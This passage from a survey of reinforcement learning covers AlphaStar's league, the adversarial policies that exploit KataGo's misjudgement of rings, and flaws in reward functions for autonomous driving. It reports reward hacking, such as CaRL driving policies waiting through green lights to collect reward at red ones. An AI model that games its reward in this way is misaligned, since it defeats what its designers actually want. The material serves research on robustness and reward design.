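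- Main exploiters trained against the main agents. Once one of them could beat all three in more than 70 per cent of games, or had run out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the human-like starting policy.
- League exploiters trained against the stored copies of all agents, to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

An exploiter only had to find one trick that beat a main agent, and the main agent then had to learn to counter it. The league ran 12 agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs, and stored almost 900 players.

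In the smaller runs, main agents alone reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A policy with a high rating can still lose to opponents it once knew how to beat. Pure self-play was rated almost as high as self-play mixed with past opponents, at 1,519 against 1,540. But when Vinyals and colleagues matched each policy against its own past versions, the worst win rate averaged 46 per cent over training for pure self-play and 71 per cent for the mixture.

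A league takes a lot of computation and is hard to reproduce on a smaller computing budget. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that one exploiter training period as long as AlphaStar's took more than ten days. When the period was shortened, the exploiters became too weak to catch up with the main agent and expose its weaknesses.

### AlphaStar's rank and the argument over its speed

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar in January 2019, after it had beaten the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. Critics said the match had tested its mechanical skill as much as its strategy. AlphaStar could see all of the visible map at once, while a human sees one screen at a time, and it gave orders with perfect precision. The limit on its actions covered several seconds at a time, so it could save actions for a superhuman burst at the decisive moment. DeepMind retrained it to use a camera view like a human's, and Komincz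 won the rematch.

For the final version, DeepMind worked out the conditions with professional players and the game's publisher. AlphaStar had to move a camera, could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and reacted with a delay. Its peak action rates were well below those of humans. It still had some advantages, such as more accurate targeting outside the camera view, though Vinyals and colleagues say it did not seem to exploit them. They also varied the action limit in training. A much lower limit made AlphaStar weaker, but so did a higher one, possibly because the policy then learned fast manoeuvres instead of strategies.

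Under these conditions AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players, which is well short of beating the world champion. The final ratings come from 30 games per race against opponents who did not know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly. In one game it lost to an unusual army of only aircraft.

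### Stratego and Generals.io, 2025 and 2026

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank becomes known only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's 2022 attempt fell short of the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training it cost a few thousand dollars. The main run took a week on 16 graphics processors and used about one five-hundredth as much computation as DeepMind's attempt.

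Ataraxos learned by self-play from the results of games, without a league or human data. To avoid cycling between strategies, it used a penalty like AlphaStar's, but one that pulled the policy towards random play instead of human play. In rock-paper-scissors, such a penalty would keep the policy from switching entirely to paper and then entirely to scissors. The penalty was strong and the updates were large early in training, and both shrank as training went on. If the penalty fades too quickly, the policy becomes predictable and easy to exploit.

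Ataraxos also searches before each move, which AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not do. A second network guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, based on the moves so far. The program samples many of these guesses, plays each candidate move forward from them, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that turn out well. This takes a little over a second per move. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to find a weakness, and was paid for every win or draw. The result is therefore better evidence of robustness than a short match would be, although it comes from only one player and 20 games.

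*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an even simpler training method for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's hidden base. The policy trained with PPO, played only against its current self and received a reward only for the result of the game. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it was the strongest player on the public ladder. It won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two best humans 189–67 and 32–18.

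A random policy almost never captures a distant base, so Straka and colleagues made early wins easier by changing the starting positions, without changing the reward. The two bases began only 2 to 6 squares apart, and the distance grew as the policy improved. They also separately tested reward shaping based on potential functions. Policies with the extra rewards led by 150 Elo points after one day of training and by 90 after two. This fits the Dota 2 experiment, where shaping also sped up learning, and the smaller lead after two days suggests that the benefit shrinks with more training. Generals.io is a much smaller game, though, with about 730 turns in a typical self-play game.

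Straka and colleagues averaged the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates and put the resulting policy on the ladder. It beat the latest network by a mean of 65 Elo points. They suggest that the averaged policy keeps some skill against opponents that the newest version no longer plays. AlphaStar needed hundreds of stored players partly for this purpose.

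## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did, without exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league. Its developer, David Wu, published it in 2019, and Go players have since used it to practise and analyse games. In 2022 researchers from MIT, Berkeley, the research institute FAR AI and elsewhere trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human beginners could beat the exploiter.

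### Training an opponent for one program

An adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) started theirs from random play and trained it much as Wu had trained KataGo, with two changes. First, it played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Second, its tree search used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's replies. The search therefore looked for moves that work against KataGo, even if a better player would refute them.

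For this, the researchers needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but they didn't need to see its weights. KataGo also had to stay the same throughout. In the games themselves, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, which Wu keeps in a public archive, so that it would have some wins to learn from. Each time it was winning often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version. At the end it played the newest version, which they gave more and more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

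The first adversary exploited KataGo's passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed because it seemed far ahead. The adversary then passed too, and won because a few of its stones were still standing in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting, so the win looks like a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. Still, the weakness was shallow. The exploit stopped working once KataGo ran 32 simulations per move, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games when KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing.

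The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It won by capturing stones, which counts under anyone's rules, and it won just as reliably when they took the rule away again:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

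The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman with about 128 or more simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 simulations per move.

Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, or 10 per cent by a later estimate. It took less than 2 per cent as many games, but much of the computing went to KataGo's own search during those games.

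### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In the following position, invented and much simplified, KataGo plays X and the adversary plays O:

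```
. O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X O
O X O O O O X O
O X O O O a X O
O X X X X X X O
. O O O O O O .
```

KataGo's 16 stones form a ring around seven of the adversary's, and more of the adversary's stones surround the ring. The ring and the group inside it each have only one liberty, the point marked a. If KataGo plays there, it captures the seven stones and the ring is safe. If it plays anywhere else, the adversary plays at a and captures all 16.

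A search would easily find the right move here, since the capture is one move away. In real games, the ring still has several liberties when the last chance to save it passes. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly built a wall around KataGo's stones. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved them with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

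According to Wu, the network judges how safe a group is by passing information from point to point along it. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties several times without detecting the repetition, so it rates the group as very safe. Such rings are rare in normal play, so self-play did little to correct the error. The researchers also broke the ring in some positions by changing one or two stones, which left the state of the game almost the same but dramatically changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo. The error therefore depends on the ring shape, although this does not prove that double counting is the reason.

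### Beaten by novices and copied by an expert

A Go novice on the team beat both adversaries. The second one also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage. But this is unlikely to fully explain its low rank, since its moves were poor from the start of the game.

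KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary, forming a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier research had suggested that in real games such loops become rarer as players get stronger, which would make self-play safe at KataGo's level.

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

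Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better. He studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's project page, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs that have lost to ring attacks. Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, so an attack learned on a public program can work on one that outsiders can't inspect.

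### Three defences, and new attacks on each

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. He picked the positions by hand and added variations. By May 2023 the original adversary was winning only 6 per cent of games against the new network without search, and none when the network searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent against KataGo at 4,096 simulations, still using ring attacks.

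In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence over a longer period and added two of their own. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against the defended program, because playing an old adversary only tests whether the program has learned to handle one known attack.

Wu kept adding hand-built positions to KataGo's training as players found new kinds of ring, until the positions made up a few tenths of a per cent of the games. The network of December 2023 no longer lost to the original adversary, but an adversary trained further won 65 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 simulations. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gave away two stones in a sequence that apparently relied on taking one back, which the rule against repeating a position forbade. This adversary won 91 per cent of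 games at 512 simulations but did much worse against deeper search. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks, and by May their win rates had fallen to 3 per cent and 0. A new adversary that built larger rings then won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues next automated the contest, training KataGo against the current adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. When KataGo was training, 18 per cent of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its ordinary skill. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo in normal play. A last adversary, trained after the final round, won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 simulations.

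All the programs beaten so far probably used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods. That might explain why they misjudge a large ring of stones. The team therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans at 32,768 simulations per move and slightly above that level at 65,536. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 simulations per move. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent, even though the transformer searched far more.

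| Defended program | An older adversary's wins | A new adversary's wins at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | A few per cent | 42% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

For the first three programs, the adversary's training used between 9 and 26 per cent as much computing as the training of the program it beat, even counting the earlier adversaries it was built from. The transformer, by contrast, had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 33,000 for the KataGo of December 2023, and the adversary's further training alone took 409 GPU-days. A much larger transformer might do better, but the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading. It was also clear on a small board. In one 11×11 position that Black was winning, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 80 per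 cent. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 per cent.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games from the first KataGo study, it cut the measured chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But those games came from the original adversary, and every defence in the table also did well against older adversaries. KataGo's developers added support for transformers in 2026, but given the results so far, that change alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

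Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, now that convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause. A policy that plays only copies of itself gains little from building a ring that neither side has learned to attack. They suggest training against a varied population, as AlphaStar did, or using the methods developed for Stratego, but tested neither. Attacks that took less computing to train would also help the defender. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from.

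### Average strength and the worst case

An Elo rating summarises results against a pool of opponents. At 512 simulations per move, KataGo rates about 4,500 by Wang and colleagues' estimate, over 600 points above the best human. Worst-case performance depends on the single most damaging opponent. Game theorists measure it as exploitability, which is how much better that opponent does than it would against perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players average 0, so that

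exploitability of π = max over π′ of E[ result of π′ against π ]

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an opponent that wins 97.3 per cent of its games averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. KataGo at 4,096 simulations is therefore almost as exploitable as a program can be, although its rating is far above any human's.

Nobody can compute this maximum for a game as large as Go. Each adversary gives only a lower bound, so researchers can conclude little from a failed attack. The first ring adversary barely improved against deep search for a few hundred GPU-days, then improved abruptly. Against the program from the nine rounds, one new adversary got stuck at a 4 per cent win rate at 4,096 simulations. If the team had stopped there, the defence would have looked sound, but the last adversary of the series won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 simulations.

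The attack was arguably unfair, since no normal opponent gets a million practice games against a player who never changes. Such practice seems to have been necessary to discover the weakness, as Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it in KataGo's three years of public use. Pelrine's wins show that the practice was not necessary for using the weakness afterwards. He later beat the KataGo of December 2023 at 4,096 simulations, on his third attempt with the larger rings, and found the transformer program the easiest of all to attack. A program that kept learning during use might resist better, but the studies did not test one.

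The positions are also contrived, because two players who are both trying to play well hardly ever produce them. This weakness matters little to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. But the adversary starts from an empty board, and KataGo is free to play anywhere. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that takes this into account. They call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over a few decisions and, without hindsight, consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur who took over would capture the stones inside the ring.

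More search helps KataGo, up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made the losing move with 1,600 simulations, and found that with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight of them. However, the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for stronger opponents. KataGo's last chance to escape came about six moves before the capture when it used modest search, and about eight moves before when it used 10 million simulations. In five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

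Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in self-driving cars could have dire consequences. The win rates against KataGo can't be used to estimate how often a car would fail among ordinary road users, because building a ring takes more than a hundred moves of deliberately hostile play. But distribution shift can put a car in an unfamiliar situation without anyone arranging it, and no one could tell from a good average score how the car would respond. Researchers therefore also use reinforcement learning to search for the failures of driving systems. For some games, the search can be done with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks directly for situations in which a policy plays badly, without training an opponent.

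## Nineteen driving studies: how reward functions are written and how they fail

KataGo's weakness probably came from the opponents it trained against, not from its reward. A driving policy can fail because of the reward itself, since someone has to express good driving as a number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the authors for missing information. Nearly all the rewards had serious faults, some of which still appear in rewards published in 2025 and 2026.

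### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward encourages a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
2. Wrong order: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse drive gets the higher return.
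3. Wrong tolerance of risk: driving pays even at a crash rate that people would not accept.
4. Loopholes: a trained policy behaves badly in a way that increases its return.
5. Missing terms: the reward leaves out something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort.
6. Double counting: two terms measure the same result, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car.
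7. Trial and error: the designers adjust the reward until the policy drives well, which may fit the reward to one algorithm and one set of tests.
8. Incomplete description: the paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an episode.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers described its reward and the related settings completely.

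By their count, 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. Some rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other cars, and others penalised steering or changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. One team noticed that its cars in a racing game did not take the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping, and none separated it from the actual goal. When a policy trained this way crashes often, it is hard to tell whether the learning algorithm or the reward is the cause.

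### A crash halfway and a parked car

To test whether reward functions rank drives as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher return.

One of the seven is the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 2 points for moving into the opposite lane and only 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage. On a 1 km route, with a top speed of 60 km/h, the returns are:

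- Arriving: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003
- Crashing halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- Staying parked: 0

Under this reward, setting off earns a higher return than staying parked, even if the car is certain to crash halfway. Arriving still earns the highest return, so a policy that could drive perfectly would do so. The fault matters on real roads because no policy there can rule out a crash.

### Indifference points

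The third check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Suppose success is worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −10 (invented values). Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return at p = 10/11, or ten successful trips for every crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen at the halfway point, the car covers 10 × 10 + 5 = 105 km per collision. Any policy that crashes less often than this gets a higher return by driving than by staying parked. To move the indifference point to one collision per million kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 100,000.

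None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. Only two ranked the crash below the parked car, and these scored driving and staying parked equally at one collision per 1.02 km and one per 0.11 km. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the normal rate for that age by 37. Even the stricter of the two rewards would score driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

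These figures are rough because they depend on assumed speeds and route lengths and leave out discounting. One of the nine rewards was also for the racing game, where road standards don't apply. But a 2,000-fold gap is too large for such assumptions to explain.

### The car that will not move

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties low. Early in training, a policy crashes often. If the penalty is heavy, staying parked scores better than driving while the policy drives this badly, so it learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs. The car at the stop line in the first section stayed put for a similar reason.

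Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for a beginner is too low for a better driver, so it should not be part of the definition of good driving. They suggest basing the true penalty on the risk that would be acceptable on a road. Training could then start with a smaller penalty and raise it to the true value as the policy improves, or start from a policy that already drives fairly well. They did not test either idea. OpenAI gradually adjusted its Dota 2 objective during training, but a thousandfold increase in the crash penalty would be a much larger change.

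### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Permanent hints can also be safe if they have the right form. In a well-known failure from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about such hints. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, the designer adds this to the reward:

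F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that the best policies are then the same with and without F. To see why, add up the shaping terms over an episode of n steps, discounted as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]
= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀), if Φ is set to 0 where an episode ends

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The remainder depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Without discounting, the circling bicycle would lose on the way back what it gained on the way out.

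CARLA's reward of one point per metre resembles potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to the metres covered and no discounting, but it doesn't meet the theorem's condition about the end of an episode. A car that crashes after 500 metres keeps its 500 points. If Φ fell to 0 at the crash, as the theorem requires, the last step would cancel them. A car that arrived would lose its points too, so the designer would need a separate reward for arriving.

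Researchers use shaping to speed up learning, as in Generals.io, but the theorem does not cover how quickly training finds the best policy.

### CaRL: paying only for progress along the route

Roach, a driving program for CARLA published in 2021, has a popular shaped reward that adds up terms for how closely the car's speed, position and heading match values calculated by hand-written rules. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained policies with this reward and found a case of reward hacking. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car standing there gets the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for much longer than green, and some policies learned to wait through the green phase for the next red one. Many of them later stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green light.

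The reward also failed when they changed a training setting. PPO divides its experience into mini-batches and adjusts the policy once for each. Larger mini-batches make it practical to gather experience from many simulators at once. Jaeger and colleagues compared Roach's reward with their own, using CARLA's driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and other infractions. Each figure is an average over five training runs:

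| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batches, the policy trained on Roach's reward didn't drive on many routes. A car standing still in its lane scores well on position and heading and loses reward only for its speed. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise help training escape this local optimum.

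Their own reward pays only for progress:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered in the current step, so a whole route is worth up to 100 points. The factors p are between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward for lesser faults. One is 0 when the car is on the wrong side of the road. Another falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it. A third is 0.5 for 50 seconds after the car comes within about a second of a collision. A car that covers 0.1 per cent of the route in a step while driving 4 km/h over the limit gets 0.05 points instead of 0.1. If it also had a near miss in the last 50 seconds, it gets 0.025. Collisions, running red lights and leaving the road end the episode. The final penalty T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else. The car gains nothing by waiting at a green light, because it gets points only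 for covering more of the route.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained with mini-batches of 16,384 on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as earlier work had used. The driving score rose to 64, against 22 for Roach with its original settings. Collisions with other vehicles were 85 per cent lower. A rule-based program, PDM-Lite, scored 73, but it is given advance information about which dangerous situation is coming. The new reward alone accounts for little of CaRL's lead over Roach. With 10 million samples, the best results for the two rewards were 38 and 34. The new reward helped mainly by making it possible to train on far more data.

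### The crash test on newer rewards

CaRL's reward fails the same test as seven of the nine older rewards, because it gives 50 − 1 = 49 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty T small so that, early in training, the policy isn't penalised for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues had criticised this practice, and the penalty does not rise later.

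A car that crashes also loses the reward for the rest of its route, but this loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. A car that crashes at 95 per cent of the route loses only 6 points. Discounting reduces the loss further, because with ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is about ten seconds. In that time a car at CaRL's average speed covers 46 metres, which is worth 4.6 points on a 1 km training route.

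Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Scenes in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early lost no further reward if it then crashed, so policies drove aggressively. The new reward includes a bonus for every step without a crash, worth 60 of the 100 points in total, so a parked car scores higher than one that crashes.

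Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compare rewards for policies trained on recorded traffic from Waymo. The simplest one subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. Another adds 0.2 for every step in which the car makes progress. The table applies the crash test to these rewards, assuming steady progress, no discounting and 80 steps for the last two:

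| Reward | Arriving | Parked | Crash halfway | Success rate above which driving pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | 0% |
| CaRL in CARLA | 100 | 0 | 49 | 0% |
| CaRL in nuPlan | 100 | 60 | 50 | 21% |
| Penalties only | 0 | 0 | −1 | Never pays |
| Penalties and progress | 16 | 0 | 7 | 0% |

The faults in how rewards rank outcomes and tolerate risk have therefore persisted. In nuPlan, a policy that crashes in almost four out of five scenes still earns more reward by driving than by staying parked. The penalties-only reward tolerates no risk, but it leaves out progress, so a car can't earn more than it would by staying parked.

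Knox and colleagues describe another fault in rewarding progress. Under CaRL's reward, a taxi service that always dropped its passengers halfway would earn an average of 50 points. A service that completed half its trips and canceled the rest before they started would earn the same average, though most people would prefer it to the first.

CaRL still uses some shaping. The car earns less reward as it moves away from the middle of its lane, because without this penalty the policy ignored lane markings. However, Jaeger and colleagues list every penalty, the discount factor, the step length and the conditions that end an episode.

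CaRL drives much better than Roach despite failing the crash test. In training, a policy that can avoid a crash and finish the route always earns more by doing so. The test matters when the choice is between a risky drive and no drive, for example in thick fog. That choice does not arise on CARLA's benchmark routes.

### Camera-based networks: CLEAR and PerlAD

CaRL receives the exact positions of everything around it from the simulator. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same multiplicative reward for a network that drives from camera images. The network first learned by imitation from 3.1 million samples. PPO then trained it to make small corrections to its planned path and speed, with 64 simulators running in parallel.

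On the long routes used to test CaRL, this raised the driving score from 18 to 40 and the success rate from 0 to 25 per cent. The gain was much smaller on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. A version built on the same language model as SimLingo, an earlier imitation-trained network, scored 85.9 against SimLingo's 85.1. Because CLEAR starts from a policy that can already drive, a heavy collision penalty should be less likely to stop it from moving. With this form of reward, crashing halfway along a route would score lower than staying parked only if the penalty exceeded half the value of the route.

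Other developers still add terms together. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PerlAD*, train a camera-based network in a simplified simulation that looks two seconds ahead. Imitation learning determines the path and reinforcement learning mainly the speed. The reward subtracts 50 for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle and 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and also penalises crossing solid lines. Progress earns at most 1 point. A fourth term penalises the distance from the path that the recorded driver took. They measured the effect of these terms on ten difficult routes:

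| Terms in the reward | Driving score | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded drive | 53.6 | 0.83 |
| Distance and collisions | 63.5 | 0.41 |
| Distance, collisions and lane lines | 67.3 | 0.21 |
| All four, including progress | 74.0 | 0.09 |
| All except distance | 65.7 | 0.31 |

Each added term helped, although ten routes are too few to measure the contributions precisely. The distance term is a form of shaping, and removing it lowered performance by 8 points. It covers behaviour the other terms leave out, such as slowing for a stop sign. But it also penalises good manoeuvres that the recorded driver did not make, and the team hopes to replace it with a reward based on human preferences.

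PerlAD's collision penalties are far larger than its reward for progress, an improvement on most older rewards, but its tolerance of risk is still high. If we ignore the distance term and discounting, a penalty of 30 and a reward of 1 keep the expected reward for driving positive until about one in 31 two-second plans ends in a crash. At the top speed of 12 metres per second, that is one collision roughly every 700 metres. Gigaflow, which trains in simulated traffic, varies its reward weights randomly during training instead of using one fixed set.

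Added reward terms do not always trap a policy. Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version of CaRL for nuPlan with a reward that summed several terms, using the same weights as the benchmark's score. This reward and twice as much training data together raised their result from 91.3 to 93.9, just above the best rule-based program. Scenes in nuPlan begin with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, so the policy can't avoid driving. In early tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the policy worse.

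### Learned rewards

Yang and colleagues report in their survey that many developers now use a benchmark's score directly as the reward. They point out that fixed rules often fail to measure whether a lane change looks natural or a car gives way at the right moment. A reward model is a network trained to score these qualities.

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to score planned paths from a single front-camera image. Ordinary driving data contains few mistakes, so they added paths that leave the road, hit something or break the law. On 5,000 test cases, the model's accuracy was 80.6 per cent for collisions, 81.2 per cent for leaving the drivable area and 97.6 per cent for traffic law. A larger language model had supplied the traffic-law labels, so the last figure measures agreement with that model.

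The team then used the scores to train a driving network on Bench2Drive:

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based reward | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus learned scores for navigation and law | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward helped even though it was wrong about collisions on about one in five paths. It was worse than exact rules where the simulator could supply them, and it was most useful for adding judgements that the rules left out. A policy can also learn to exploit a reward model's errors. Knox and colleagues warn that nobody can fully verify a learned reward without already knowing the correct one, though their checks can expose some faults.

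Comfort fell in every case, and most sharply with the reward that gave the best driving score. It also fell in the other camera-based networks. PerlAD scores 22 for comfort, against 49 for the imitation-trained network it builds on, and the version of CLEAR that matches SimLingo scores 31, against SimLingo's 34. PerlAD's reward has no comfort term. Chen and colleagues' rewards include one, but nearly every path in their data gets the full comfort score, so the term probably had little effect on training. Part of the drop may come from cars that used to get stuck and now drive, since a stationary car scores well on comfort.

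## Gigaflow: learning to drive in simulated traffic without human data

CaRL learned to drive in CARLA, where hand-written rules control the other cars. In February 2025, a team at Apple published *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulator and training method called Gigaflow. Every road user in Gigaflow learns through self-play, without recordings of human driving. The resulting policy beat the best earlier programs on three driving benchmarks. In simulated traffic with copies of itself, it drove 3 million km between incidents, but this figure does not measure its safety on real roads.

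### One policy for every road user

To keep the simulation fast, Gigaflow represents cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians as rectangles that move over a map, and it uses no camera images. The team took eight road networks from CARLA, totaling 136 km of road, and stretched, slanted and mirrored them to make 128 variants.

Each simulated world contains 1 to 150 agents, which start at random places and head for random destinations, with up to three waypoints on the way. The same neural network controls them all. For each agent, it receives the agent's speed and position in its lane, the nearby road edges and stop lines, the distance to the goal along each lane, and the size, position and speed of the 20 nearest road users. It does not receive other agents' destinations. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each a change in forward and sideways acceleration. It has no memory and does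 not search ahead.

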